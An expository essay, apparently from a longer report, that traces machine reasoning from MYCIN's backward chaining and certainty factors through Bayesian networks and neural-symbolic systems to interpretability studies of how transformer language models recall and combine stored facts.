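Forward chaining starts from the facts. When a mechanic enters that the headlamps are dim, the engine uses the first rule to conclude that the battery is weak, then the second to conclude that the car needs charging. Backward chaining starts from a question, such as whether the car needs charging. The engine finds the second rule, so it has to check whether the battery is weak. It then finds the first rule, so it has to check whether the headlamps are dim. No rule determines that, so the program prompts the mechanic for the answer.

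MYCIN mainly used backward chaining. The University of Texas at Austin's *Rule-Based Expert Systems* reduces the method to a short function. Given a goal, the function first checks whether the goal is already among the known facts. If not, it looks for a rule that would establish the goal and calls itself on each of that rule's conditions. If it finds no such rule, it asks the user. MYCIN itself tried every rule relevant to the goal, because most of its rules were uncertain and one successful rule did not settle the question.

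If-then rules are much older than computers. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments* mentions Babylonian tablets from about 650 BC, one of which predicts that a man will die if a horse enters his house and bites someone. An inference engine could apply this rule correctly, and anyone could follow the argument, but the argument would be valid and still unsound because the rule is false.

### Certainty factors

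The specialists who helped write MYCIN's rules often said that a finding "suggests" a conclusion or "lends credence to" it, so the researchers gave most rules a certainty factor, a number between −1 and 1. A positive factor means the evidence makes the conclusion more credible, and a negative factor means it makes the conclusion less credible. Heckerman (2016), in *The Certainty-Factor Model*, stresses that the factor measures a change in belief, not the probability that the conclusion is true.

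Suppose a rule has strength 0.7 and two premises: that a bacterium is rod-shaped, and that it fails to hold a certain dye. The program has established the first with certainty 0.9 and the second with certainty 0.8. A conjunction is only as certain as its weakest part, so the engine takes the lower figure and multiplies it by the strength of the rule:

0.7 × min(0.9, 0.8) = 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56

If a second rule supports the same conclusion with a factor of 0.4, the engine combines the two by the formula a + b − ab:

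0.56 + 0.4 − (0.56 × 0.4) = 0.736

The second rule closes 40% of the gap between 0.56 and 1. Further evidence can bring the total closer to 1 but never past it. MYCIN's rules could also use a premise only if its certainty was above 0.2, which spared doctors questions about very unlikely possibilities.

The factors were less precise than they look. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, an account of how MYCIN handled uncertain rules, describes a 1979 experiment by Clancey and Cooper. They rounded the factors to coarser and coarser scales and ran MYCIN on ten cases of meningitis. When they allowed only 0, 0.5 and 1, the list of suspected organisms changed in nine cases, but the recommended treatment changed in only three. One drug often works against several organisms, so MYCIN could be wrong about the organism and still recommend the same drug.

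A factor could also mix different kinds of judgment. MYCIN had a rule that suggested treating burned patients for *Pseudomonas*, a bacterium that often causes fatal infections and resists most common antibiotics. The rule's factor partly reflected how dangerous the infection was, so a doctor could not tell from it how likely the infection was.

### How MYCIN explained its questions and conclusions

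A doctor could ask about MYCIN's reasoning during a consultation by typing WHY or HOW. *Methods for Generating Explanations* (Scott, Clancey and colleagues, 1977) reproduces a session in which the doctor types WHY after being asked whether a patient caught an infection in hospital. MYCIN displays the purpose of the question, which is to help determine the category of the organism, and lists what it has already established: the organism is rod-shaped, gram-negative (the result of a dye test), and able to grow with or without oxygen. It then displays the rule it is trying to apply. If the patient did not catch the infection in hospital, there is "strongly suggestive evidence", with a factor of 0.8, that the organism belongs to the family Enterobacteriaceae.

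When the doctor types WHY again, MYCIN shows the next rule in the chain, which uses the category to identify the organism. HOW follows the chain in the other direction. If the doctor asks how MYCIN established that the organism can grow with or without oxygen, the program cites another rule and its certainty factor. If the doctor asks how it established the result of the dye test, the program prints "You said so" and the number of the question the doctor answered.

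MYCIN could give these explanations because it recorded every goal it pursued, every rule it tried and, if a rule failed, the reason. The researchers had built the rules from a library of 60 basic components, each with an English template, so the program could translate any rule into a readable sentence. Its explanations were faithful because they came from the record of the rules that had produced the conclusion.

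But MYCIN could not explain to a doctor why catching an infection outside hospital points to Enterobacteriaceae. *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* recounts that Davis, who developed the explanation facility, had noticed in 1976 that MYCIN contained neither justifications for its rules nor knowledge of how to plan a diagnosis. Čyras and colleagues describe the same weakness in the first generation of expert systems (programs that apply specialist knowledge in this way). Those systems could list the rules that had led to a decision but provided little information about their overall goals and strategy. Later systems also explained their strategy.

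### Testing MYCIN against doctors

*An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) compared the program with doctors on ten difficult cases of meningitis. A physician who did not know MYCIN's methods chose the cases from a county hospital's records. Five infectious disease specialists on the Stanford faculty, a postdoctoral fellow in infectious diseases, a resident and a medical student each recommended treatment after reading the same summaries that the researchers had used to run MYCIN. Together with MYCIN's prescription and the treatment the hospital had actually given, this made ten prescriptions for each case.

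Eight specialists from other institutions judged the prescriptions without knowing who had written them or that one came from a computer. They called a prescription acceptable if it was equivalent to what they would have given or was a reasonable alternative.

| Source of the prescriptions | Ratings of "acceptable" (of 80) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 | 65% |
| Best-rated faculty specialist | 50 | 62.5% |
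| Infectious disease fellow | 48 | 60% |
| Treatment actually given | 46 | 57.5% |
| Five faculty specialists, average | 44.4 | 55.5% |
| Resident | 36 | 45% |
| Medical student | 24 | 30% |

MYCIN's recommendations also covered every treatable organism, whereas two of the faculty specialists each missed one. The hospital's doctors had missed none either, but they had prescribed more drugs. They gave two or three drugs in eight of the cases, and in six of those, one or none would have been enough.

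Yu and colleagues acknowledge that ten cases is a small number. MYCIN beat the best faculty specialist by only two ratings out of 80, so the study is stronger evidence that MYCIN's advice was comparable to a specialist's than that it was better. The judges also saw only the prescriptions, so they could not have noticed if MYCIN had reached a good one through bad reasoning.

### Why rules break

MYCIN never entered routine clinical use. Its success in the evaluation depended on years of work by specialists, who had to state what they knew as rules. Baaj, Bouraoui and colleagues (2024), in *Synergies Between Machine Learning and Reasoning*, call this the knowledge acquisition bottleneck and say that it was central in limiting industry's use of such systems. More expressive rule languages do not remove the problem, because they are generally harder for a machine to reason with.

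Hand-written rules also fail when a case has a feature that their author did not foresee. The garage's program would diagnose a weak battery in a car whose headlamps were dim because they were dirty. Someone could add an exception for dirty lenses, then another for failing bulbs, but each new rule may interact with the existing ones. In 1976 Jan Aikins, who worked on MYCIN, wrote to her colleagues that she doubted that a doctor in Boston could add a meningitis rule without making the system worse.

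When rules are uncertain, replacing one rule with several that are logically equivalent to it can change the result. Suppose that any one of three findings, A, B or C, supports diagnosis D with a factor of 0.5, and a patient has all three. If an expert writes the single rule "if A or B or C, then D", the result is 0.5. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support* explains that MYCIN's format encouraged experts to write three separate rules instead. The program combines their factors as if each added new evidence, which gives 1 − 0.5³ = 0.875.

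Heckerman traces this kind of error to a property of logical rules that uncertain rules lack. If two lines are parallel, they do not meet, no matter how someone learned that they are parallel or what else that person knows. By contrast, three news reports of thousands of deaths are much less convincing if all three journalists relied on the same telephone interview. Certainty factors combine in the same way whether or not the reports share a source.

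### Bayes' rule

Probabilistic systems store how likely each cause is and how often it produces particular effects. When someone observes an effect, the system uses Bayes' rule to calculate the new probability of each possible cause.

Suppose 1% of a population has a disease. A test detects 90% of the people who have it, but gives a positive result for 5% of those who do not. Out of 10,000 people, 100 have the disease and 90 of them test positive. Of the 9,900 people without it, 495 test positive too. In total, 585 people test positive, so a person with a positive result has a 90 in 585 chance, or about 15%, of having the disease.

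The same calculation is easier to repeat with odds. Before the test, the odds of having the disease are 1 to 99. Bayes' rule multiplies them by the likelihood ratio, which shows how much more often a positive result occurs in people with the disease than in people without it:

λ = 0.90 / 0.05 = 18

The new odds are 18 to 99, which is again about 15%. If a second, independent test is also positive, the program multiplies by 18 again, and the odds become 324 to 99, or about 77%. "Independent" here means that the first result does not change the chance of a positive second result, either among people with the disease or among people without it. If some substance in the patient's blood triggers false positives on both tests, the second result adds much less evidence.

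In 1986 Heckerman proved that this arithmetic is closely related to MYCIN's. If the certainty factor for supporting evidence is defined as (λ − 1)/λ, the formula a + b − ab follows exactly from Bayes' rule, provided the evidence is independent in the sense just described. The positive test has a factor of 17/18, or about 0.94, but the patient has only a 15% chance of being ill, because the factor does not account for how rare the disease is.

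Keeping the two kinds of number separate also makes a system easier to reuse in a new setting. In a specialist clinic where 10% of patients have the disease, a patient who tests positive has about a 67% chance of having it. To calculate this, the clinic has to change only the prevalence, provided the test performs equally well on its patients. A doctor who had written a single rule from the symptom to the disease would have to estimate the rule's strength again. Heckerman adds that doctors generally prefer to estimate how often a disease causes a symptom rather than how strongly a symptom points to a disease.

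### Bayesian networks

Most problems involve many uncertain facts that depend on one another. A Bayesian network represents each fact as a node in a diagram, with an arrow from one node to another when the first directly affects the probability of the second. Each node has a table of its probabilities for every combination of values of the nodes that point to it.

In Heckerman's example, Mr Holmes hears from two neighbours, Dr Watson and Mrs Gibbons, that his burglar alarm is ringing. A burglary can set off the alarm, but so can an earthquake, which would probably be on the radio. The network has arrows from burglary and earthquake to alarm, from alarm to each neighbour's call, and from earthquake to the newscast. Using the initials of the six events, with n for the newscast, the probability of any combination is:

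p(e, b, a, n, w, g) = p(e) p(b) p(a | e, b) p(n | e) p(w | a) p(g | a)

Holmes needs only 12 numbers to fill the tables. Without the diagram, he would need 63 to cover every combination of six yes-or-no events. He needs fewer because the diagram omits some arrows. For instance, no arrow runs from burglary to Watson, because once Holmes knows whether the alarm rang, a burglary makes no further difference to whether Watson calls.

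On Heckerman's figures, the probability of a burglary is 0.01% before anyone calls and about 0.16% after both calls. If the radio then reports an earthquake, the probability falls to about 0.06%, because the earthquake offers another explanation for the alarm. The certainty-factor version wrongly raises belief in a burglary, because news of an earthquake increases belief in the alarm, which in turn increases belief in a burglary through the rule "if alarm, then burglary".

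Someone could add a rule that an earthquake makes a burglary less likely, but the rule would also apply when nobody had reported an alarm, and in that case an earthquake should not change the probability of a burglary. In *From Certainty Factors to Belief Networks*, Heckerman and MYCIN co-creator Shortliffe accept that Bayesian networks overcome many of the limitations of certainty factors.

A person can inspect a network's arrows and challenge any number in its tables. But the calculation is harder to follow than a chain of rules, because Holmes never observes the alarm or the earthquake directly. To find the probability of a burglary, the program must add up the probabilities of every combination of alarm and earthquake, including those where one or both didn't happen.

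### Markov logic networks

A Bayesian network for Holmes's house covers that house only. Logical rules can cover every house at once, and Markov logic, which Duan and colleagues cite from work by Richardson and Domingos in 2006, combines such rules with probabilities. Each rule has a weight, and a situation that breaks the rule becomes less probable instead of impossible. The probability of a complete situation x is:

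P(x) = (1/Z) exp(Σᵢ wᵢ nᵢ(x))

Here wᵢ is the weight of rule i, and nᵢ(x) is the number of instances of that rule that hold in situation x. Z is the sum of the exponential terms for all possible situations, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose the garage's only rule is that a car left outside in the frost has a weak battery, and the rule has weight 1.5. The mechanic knows that a particcar was left outside in the frost. If its battery is weak, the rule holds and the exponential term is e^1.5, or about 4.48. If the battery is healthy, the rule fails and the term is e⁰, or 1. The probability of a weak battery is therefore 4.48/(4.48 + 1), or about 82%. A larger weight would bring the probability closer to 100%, and an infinite weight would make the rule an ordinary logical one.

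With one car there are two situations to compare, but with 100 cars there are 2¹⁰⁰, which is more than 10³⁰. If the rules apply to each car separately, the program can calculate the probabilities one car at a time. But if a rule links the cars, for example because cars in the same fleet tend to have batteries from the same supplier, the program may have to consider many cars together.

Duan and colleagues identify this combinatorial explosion as the main weakness of probabilistic reasoning. Programs can reduce the work by exploiting missing links between facts, as Heckerman describes for Bayesian networks, or by computing approximate answers. Approximation gives a person another thing to check, because it can cause errors even if every rule and weight is reasonable.

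### Reasoning from past cases

Rules and probability tables state general knowledge, whereas a case-based system stores particular cases with their outcomes and reasons from those that resemble the new one. Baaj and colleagues explain that the system transfers a stored case's outcome to the new case by analogy, adapting it for differences between the cases.

Suppose a garage wants to estimate how long it will take to replace the clutch in a four-wheel-drive car. Its program searches the records and finds that the same job took four hours on the two-wheel-drive version of that model. Other pairs of jobs in the records suggest that four-wheel drive adds about an hour, so the program estimates five. When the mechanic finishes, the garage records the actual time, and the next estimate can draw on it without anyone writing a new rule.

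The mechanic can see the earlier job and the adjustment, and may object that the earlier car was nearly new whereas this one has rusted bolts. Judging such a comparison is often easier than judging a general rule. However, the program needs a measure of similarity, and that measure may give weight to the wrong features. If it treated colour as important, it would retrieve jobs on cars of the same colour. A case-based system also assumes that similar cases usually have similar outcomes, and its records may contain nothing like a new case.

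Baaj and colleagues argue that the boundary between learning and reasoning is less clear than people often assume, because case-based reasoning systems reason directly about data.

### Neural modules

Neural-symbolic systems are designed to combine the explicit structure of symbolic reasoning with neural networks' ability to learn from examples. Duan and colleagues describe them as chains of modules, each with a specific function. One type is the neural module network, for which they cite a 2016 work by Andreas and colleagues.

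Suppose that such a system receives a photograph of a car park and the question "What colour is the car to the left of the van?" It might answer as follows:

1. A parser, which analyses the grammar of the question, chooses the modules and the order in which to run them.
2. A "find van" module gives every region of the photograph a score for how well it matches a van.
3. A "left of" module turns these scores into a new map that favours the regions to the left of the van.
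4. A "find car" module makes its own map, and an "and" module keeps the regions that score highly on both.
5. A "describe colour" module uses the image features in those regions to give each colour a probability, and the system outputs the most probable one.

The system stores its knowledge partly in the layout of the modules and partly in their trained weights. The photograph and the question supply the observed facts. A person can inspect the layout and the map each module produces, which is much more than an ordinary network allows.

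The modules are differentiable, which means the training program can calculate how a small change to any weight would affect the error in the final answer. Engineers can therefore train all the modules together. The same modules can then work in new arrangements, for example to find the colour of a van to the left of a car.

The weakness is that a module might not do what its name describes. If engineers train the system only on questions and correct answers, nothing directly rewards the "find van" module for finding vans. It might highlight any large vehicle, or it might do the "left of" module's job and highlight the car next to the van, and the final answer could still be right. The names describe what the engineers intended, so anyone relying on them has to check each module's output on photographs where the correct regions are known. Engineers can also train the modules on photographs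 with those regions marked, but this takes more human work.

In a more recent approach, a language model translates the problem for a conventional logic program, which then does the formal reasoning.

### Retrieved evidence

The designers of a neural module network must decide in advance what kinds of module it will need. Duan and colleagues say that experts usually design such symbolic functions by hand, which makes the systems hard to extend. Neural-evidence systems avoid this by retrieving relevant evidence and giving it to a neural network along with the question. The evidence can be ordinary text or structured facts, because the network does not have to combine it by logical rules.

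Some questions need more than one search. An example is "Which river separates the birthplace of the philosopher Charles Peirce from Boston?" A system for multi-hop questions, which require facts from several documents, could proceed in this way:

1. The retriever converts the question into a list of numbers and looks for passages with similar lists. It finds a biography stating that Peirce was born in Cambridge, Massachusetts.
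2. The system adds this passage to the question and searches again. It finds an article stating that Cambridge lies across the Charles River from Boston.
3. A second network, the reader, takes the question and both passages and selects "Charles River" as the answer.

Most of the knowledge is in the documents, so engineers can update it without retraining the networks. Their weights store how to match questions with passages and pick out answers. A person can read both passages and confirm that they support the answer, which makes the system useful for checking facts. Many chatbots now retrieve documents in a similar way.

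But we cannot tell from the passages how the reader used them. It could have answered "the Charles River" without using the biography, because the Charles is a well-known river in Boston. An experimenter could test this by replacing Cambridge in the biography with another town, supplying an article about that town, and seeing whether the answer changes.

### The dilemma in 2020

In 2020, Duan and colleagues described a dilemma between interpretability and performance. It affected all four families, which performed worse than black-box networks on most practical language tasks, such as answering questions and classifying text. Duan's group planned to illustrate this with the success of pre-trained networks on four tests. These networks learn from large amounts of text before engineers adapt them to a task. One test was a New York State science exam for eighth-grade pupils, and another required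 calculations based on facts in a passage. The third tested logical reasoning, and the fourth tested drawing conclusions from rules written in ordinary language, which was close to what engineers had once built inference engines to do.

Duan and colleagues expected the dilemma to be "only a short-term phenomenon" because of rapid progress in building knowledge bases, in pre-training, in methods for interpreting models and in combining neural networks with symbols. Pre-training was an awkward reason for this expectation, since it had also produced the black-box models that were performing best.

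## How does a language model reason from knowledge stored in training?

After training, a language model can complete sentences about Texas, although nobody entered a fact such as "Austin is the capital of Texas" and the model has no list of rules like MYCIN's. To find out whether it reasons from this stored knowledge, researchers have to work out how it recalls a single fact and whether it can combine two facts.

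### How a transformer recalls a fact

Nearly all large language models are transformers, neural networks that process text in a stack of layers. The model turns each token into a vector, a list of thousands of numbers, and every layer adds something to the vector at each position in the text. Within a layer, attention copies information from earlier positions to later ones, and a feed-forward network then processes each position separately.

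Geva and colleagues proposed in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2021) that the feed-forward networks, which hold about two thirds of a transformer's weights, act as its memory. Leaving out some details, the output of such a network for a vector x is:

FF(x) = Σᵢ f(x · kᵢ) vᵢ

Each kᵢ is a "key" and each vᵢ a "value", and both consist of weights fixed by training. The product x · kᵢ measures how well the vector matches key i, and the function f reduces a poor match to roughly zero. The network therefore adds the values whose keys match. The team examined which texts activated particular keys in a 16-layer model and found recognisable patterns. Keys in the lower layers mostly matched wording, such as phrases with the same last word, while keys in the upper layers more often matched topics.

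Meng and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, used a method called causal tracing to look for where a model stores individual facts. They gave a model a sentence about the Space Needle that it would normally complete with "Seattle", and added random noise to the vectors for "Space Needle" until it no longer did. They then restored the original vectors one at a time. Restoring vectors in the middle layers, at the last token of the name, was especially effective at bringing "Seattle" back, and the feed-forward networks accounted for much of this effect. They also changed the weights of one such network so that the model placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome.

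*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase and colleagues, 2023) found that causal tracing, which had seemed to show where the model stored its facts, was a poor guide to which layer to edit. Editing a different layer often worked just as well. Tracing shows which vectors carry information during a calculation, and a successful edit shows that changing certain weights can change the answer, but neither proves that a fact is stored in one place.

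Later research describes recall as involving several layers and positions. Neel Nanda, who leads research on the internal workings of language models at Google DeepMind, gives an example in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), a set of responses that Anthropic invited to one of its papers. The model has to complete "Michael Jordan plays the sport of". Attention brings "Michael" to the position of "Jordan", and the feed-forward layers use the combined vector as a key to add much of what the model has stored about Jordan, including "basketball" and "Chicago". This happens before the model has processed "plays the sport of", because a transformer of this kind reads from left to right. Attention later brings "basketball" to the end of the sentence, where the model produces its answer.

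In Nanda's account, recall is closer to forward chaining than to MYCIN's backward chaining, because the model retrieves the facts from the name alone and then uses the question to select among them. The stored facts are much harder to read than rules, though. In 2023, Nanda and three colleagues tried to work out how neurons in the early layers look up an athlete's sport, and largely failed.

### The capital of the state containing Dallas

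Recalling one fact requires no inference. Completing the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" seems to require inference, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. But the model might instead have learned a direct association between "Dallas", "capital" and "Austin", which would produce the same answer.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, investigated how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, completes this sentence. They could not simply read its neurons, because a typical neuron performs several apparently unrelated functions. Instead, they built an attribution graph, a diagram of the steps that lead to an answer:

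1. They trained a second network to imitate Haiku's feed-forward layers with 30 million "features", only a few of which are active at once. They labelled features by looking at the texts that activate them, so a feature that is active in passages about Texas might get the label "Texas".
2. They ran the prompt through this replacement, using the attention patterns from Haiku itself. "Error nodes" made up the difference wherever the imitation was inexact.
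3. They calculated how strongly each active feature influenced later features and the output. The features became the nodes of the graph and the influences became its edges.
4. They removed the parts that contributed little, and grouped features with similar meanings by hand.

In the resulting graph, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, which combine with "capital" features to promote the output "Austin". The graph also contains a path from "Dallas" to "Austin" that bypasses "Texas", so the model uses both inference and association.

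A graph of the replacement model is only a hypothesis about Haiku, so Lindsey and colleagues tested it on the original model. When they suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features weakened but the features for naming a capital hardly changed, and the model gave other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, the model completed the sentence with something that was not a capital.

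They then replaced Texas with California. To find the "California" features, they built a second graph for the same sentence with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas". When they suppressed the "Texas" features in the Dallas prompt and activated the "California" features from the Oakland prompt, the model answered "Sacramento". An association between Dallas and Austin alone would not explain this answer. The team could also insert places that are not American states, but some of these needed a stronger intervention, perhaps because they fit less naturally into the same calculation.

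The Dallas case is good evidence that this model can draw an unwritten intermediate conclusion and use it, but weaker evidence about how often models do this. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their published examples from those successes. Even in these examples, the graphs captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing. The method also takes Haiku's attention patterns as given, so a graph can't show why the model attended to one word rather than another.

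Most of their other graphs also contained several routes to an answer. For the question about Michael Jordan's sport, one route ran from features for Jordan to "basketball". Another ran from the word "sport" and promoted sports in general, without using any knowledge of Jordan.

The graphs also suggest how Haiku distinguishes facts it has stored from facts it lacks. Features for being unable to answer a question are active by default, and features for a familiar name suppress them. This mechanism can fail when Haiku has stored the name but not the fact. In one case, Haiku credited a researcher with a paper that other people had written, apparently because the researcher's name was familiar enough to suppress those features. An inference engine can detect that it has no rule for a goal and ask the user, whereas Haiku seems to estimate from the name whether it is likely to have an answer.

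### When stored facts do not combine

*The Reversal Curse* (Berglund et al., 2023) found that language models that learn a fact in one direction often cannot recall it in the other. A person who learns that Mary Lee Pfeiffer is Tom Cruise's mother can also say who her son is. But while GPT-4 correctly named celebrities' parents 79% of the time, it named the child only 33% of the time when given the parents.

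Books and websites mention Tom Cruise far more often than his mother, which makes this comparison hard to interpret. Berglund and colleagues therefore also trained models on invented facts, such as "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*". In one test, every training sentence put the description before the name. A version of GPT-3 then gave the correct name for a description about 97% of the time, but almost never gave the correct description for a name. The models could reverse a fact if it was in the prompt, so the problem lies in how they store or retrieve facts.

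The key-value account probably explains this. The vector for "Tom Cruise" can match a key whose value includes his mother without the vector for "Mary Lee Pfeiffer" matching a key whose value includes her son. The model may need a separate entry for each direction, and a sentence in one order may train only one of them. A symbolic program needs only one entry because it can search a list of mothers and sons by either name.

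*Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (Golovneva et al., 2024) describes a partial remedy. Golovneva and colleagues trained models on ordinary text and on the same text in reverse order, with names kept intact, which made the models much better at reversed questions. This training probably stores the reversed fact in the model rather than teaching the model to infer it. Nwadike and colleagues mention another workaround, which some of them had studied earlier. If a passage repeats itself, a model can sometimes reach an earlier fact by continuing forward to the repetition. So a correct answer to a reversed question does not prove that the model inferred it by reversing a fact it had learned.

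Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) tested whether models can combine two facts that they learned separately, in a paper first called *The Two-Hop Curse*. For example, a model might learn from one document that Arlo is married to Wren, and from another that Wren was born in Lisbon. The researchers trained models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on invented facts like these and asked questions like "Where was Arlo's spouse born?" Because the people did not exist, the models could not have seen these questions answered anywhere.

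The models could answer such questions when allowed to write out intermediate steps, but did no better than chance when they had to answer immediately. They succeeded without written steps if the two facts had appeared in the same training document, or if both were in the prompt. A later version of the paper adds that models could combine an invented fact with a real one they had already learned. Models can therefore combine stored facts within a forward pass, but a model that has learned both facts may still be unable to combine them this way.

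One possible reason is the order of the layers. Lindsey and colleagues describe earlier research that found some two-step questions fail because the second step comes too late. If a model identifies Wren only in its upper layers, but Wren's birthplace is stored in a lower layer, the computation has already passed the layer it needs. Facts about famous people and places appear in many documents, so the model may have stored them in more than one layer. That would explain why the facts about Dallas, Texas and Austin combine more easily than those about Arlo, Wren and Lisbon, though nobody has shown that this is the cause.

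### Why a forward pass has a fixed number of steps

A transformer with 80 layers uses all 80 for every token, whether it is completing a common phrase or a long calculation. Each layer can process all positions in the prompt at the same time, so a longer prompt adds parallel work but no sequential steps.

Suppose a ball is under one of five cups, and a prompt lists a series of cup swaps. A person can follow the ball one swap at a time, which takes as many steps as there are swaps. A model could save steps by combining neighbouring swaps into pairs, then the pairs into fours, but the number of rounds would still grow with the length of the list. So a model might have enough layers for 20 swaps but too few for 20,000.

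Merrill and Sabharwal proved a general limit of this kind in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2023) by showing that constant-depth threshold circuits can simulate a transformer's forward pass. These circuits are networks of simple gates, each of which checks whether enough of its inputs are on. They can become wider for longer inputs but not deeper. The problems they can solve form the class TC⁰.

Merrill and Sabharwal assume a fixed number of layers and that the number of binary digits in each stored number grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. Their theorem implies that no such transformer can solve the cup problem for lists of every length if the problem lies outside TC⁰, which most specialists believe but nobody has proved. The theorem is also consistent with any particular model solving every list up to some length.

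A chain of thought allows more computation because the model can run again after each token. Merrill and Sabharwal analysed an idealised setting in a second paper. Nwadike and colleagues explain that, in this setting, a transformer that writes t(n) tokens for an input of length n can simulate any t(n)-step computation on a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. In the cups example, the model could write the ball's position after each swap, then work out the next position using only the last one and the next swap.

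This proof uses a simplified form of attention and a slightly modified transformer. It shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them. A model gains little if it can write only a few tokens regardless of the list's length, because the number of extra steps has to grow with the problem.

Writing down an intermediate result helps a model because the token enters at the first layer, so every layer can use it. Attention already lets a model read vectors from earlier positions, but each layer can read only what lower layers computed there. If a result first appears in layer 70, layer 10 cannot read it at the next position unless the model has written it down. For example, once a model writes "Arlo's spouse is Wren", its lower layers can look up Wren's birthplace. However, a token carries much less information than the vector that produced it.

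### Intermediate conclusions as unspoken words

The Dallas experiment required a trained replacement model and a graph for each prompt. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) uses a method that takes less computation, the Jacobian lens, to find intermediate conclusions in newer Claude models. The lens measures which words a vector inside the model tends to make it produce, immediately or later in the text.

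To build the lens, the researchers calculate how a tiny change to a vector in layer ℓ would change the vectors in the final layer:

J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t]

Here h_ℓ,t is the vector in layer ℓ at position t, h_final,t′ is the final vector at the same position or a later one, and E is the average over positions and over 1,000 text samples. Averaging separates a vector's general tendency to produce a word from how the vector is used in one particular text. To read a vector, the researchers multiply it by J_ℓ and apply the model's usual conversion from final vectors to word scores, which gives a ranked list of words.

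For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8". In the middle layers, the lens shows "spider", a word in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the part of each vector that corresponded to "spider" with the part for "ant", the answer became "6".

They repeated this with 50 questions of the same type, choosing each replacement at random from the same category as the original. The swap made the new correct answer the model's most likely output in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. A failed swap doesn't necessarily mean the model had no intermediate conclusion, since the lens may have captured it badly.

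The swaps might also have succeeded because the vector for "spider" already contains some of "8", so that replacing it with "ant" directly inserts some of "6". Gurnee and colleagues checked this by swapping the answers too. Swapping the intermediate concepts took effect earlier than swapping the answers, by a margin of about 17% of the model's depth, which suggests that the model uses "spider" before it has worked out "8".

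Nanda considered a similar alternative, in which a model asked for the capital of the country that makes champagne might combine a general "Frenchness" with "capital city" and get Paris without first identifying France. He thinks this unlikely because, in the middle layers, swapping the country worked much better than swapping the capital. He also reports reproducing the core findings on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model from another developer. But on some of the Qwen prompts he examined, the two swaps worked about equally well, so the alternative is harder to rule out there.

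The part of a model's activity that the lens can express in words is small but has an unusually large effect on reasoning. In a test with 90 two-step questions, Gurnee and colleagues used a method other than the lens to find the vector for each intermediate concept, then split it into the part that the lens could express and the remainder. The lens part was about 10 to 15% of the vector's variance. Swapping it changed the answer as intended in 61% of trials, while swapping the much larger remainder did so in 28%. When the researchers swapped the remainder and also prevented the lens part from changing, the success rate fell to 6%.

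A model can use the same intermediate conclusion for several purposes. When the team replaced "France" with "China", the model gave China's capital, language or continent, depending on the question. Swaps were less reliable across a wider set of concepts, working in 76 of 192 trials at standard strength and 101 at double strength. Countries were the easiest to replace, and number words were among the hardest.

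Some processing does not depend on these words. The researchers gave the model a passage in Spanish. After they swapped "Spanish" for "French", the model named French as the passage's language and Victor Hugo as a famous author in that language, but when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote in Spanish. A model apparently uses much of its stored knowledge, such as how to write grammatical Spanish, in ways the lens cannot detect.

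The researchers also removed the ten strongest lens words at each position, except those the model was about to produce. In the most extensive version, accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero, but the model could still classify the sentiment of a text or find an answer in a passage. Performance on school mathematics problems fell much less when the model wrote out its working than when it answered directly. This fits the theoretical results, because the model does not have to hold written steps internally.

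When a model does arithmetic without writing out the steps, each step uses up layers. Given "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7", Opus 4.5 answers 49. The lens shows 21 becoming the top-ranked word about 70% of the way through the model, 42 at about 78%, and 49 only in the final layers. A long enough calculation would need more steps than the layers could provide.

A follow-up, *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026), extends this approach to models that also process images. In 40 cases, researchers showed the model a national flag and asked for the country's capital, so the model had to identify the country and then the city. Changing the representation of the country could redirect the answer, and changing the representation of the city as well gave the researchers more control.

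### Is it a global workspace?

Gurnee and colleagues interpret their results through global workspace theory, which compares the conscious mind to a shared workspace. Many specialised processes work in isolation, and a small amount of information enters the workspace, where they can all use it. The experiments support part of this interpretation, since a few of the model's representations are available for many different tasks. The researchers don't claim that a language model has the whole architecture the theory describes in the brain, and they take no position on whether the model has experiences.

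Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, compare the findings with the version of the theory they helped develop for the brain. They find many similarities but say "ignition", the sudden all-or-nothing entry of information into the workspace, has not been fully demonstrated. Gurnee's team later gave the model mixtures of two country names and found that its middle layers settled sharply on one of them, which is some evidence for ignition. The workspace also seems larger than a human one. About 25 words can be active at once, though Dehaene and Naccache suggest that these represent a much smaller number of ideas. A forward pass also lacks the loops of activity that the brain uses to sustain a thought.

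Nanda accepts that models have some kind of working memory for intermediate results, but doesn't feel qualified to judge whether it is analogous to a global workspace. The working memory matters more for machine reasoning than the analogy does. If a model reaches "8" through the intermediate conclusion "spider", it has combined stored facts, whether or not its working memory resembles anything in a brain.

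### How much of the inference can a person inspect?

The Jacobian lens is quick to use once someone has calculated the matrices, and anyone can read the words it produces. But a list containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" does not show how the model connected them. The lens can show a premise and a conclusion, but not the rule that links them, which MYCIN's explanations included.

The lens can also miss the premises. It has one entry for each token in the vocabulary, so a concept such as "prompt injection" appears as two separate words, and an idea without a short name may not appear clearly. Even the researchers can't make sense of some of the lists. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of models, notes that the lens is most informative between about 38% and 92% of the depth of Claude Sonnet 4.5. In roughly the first third of the model,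 the lens's output is mostly noise, and Gurnee and colleagues don't know whether those layers lack such concepts or the lens fails to read them.

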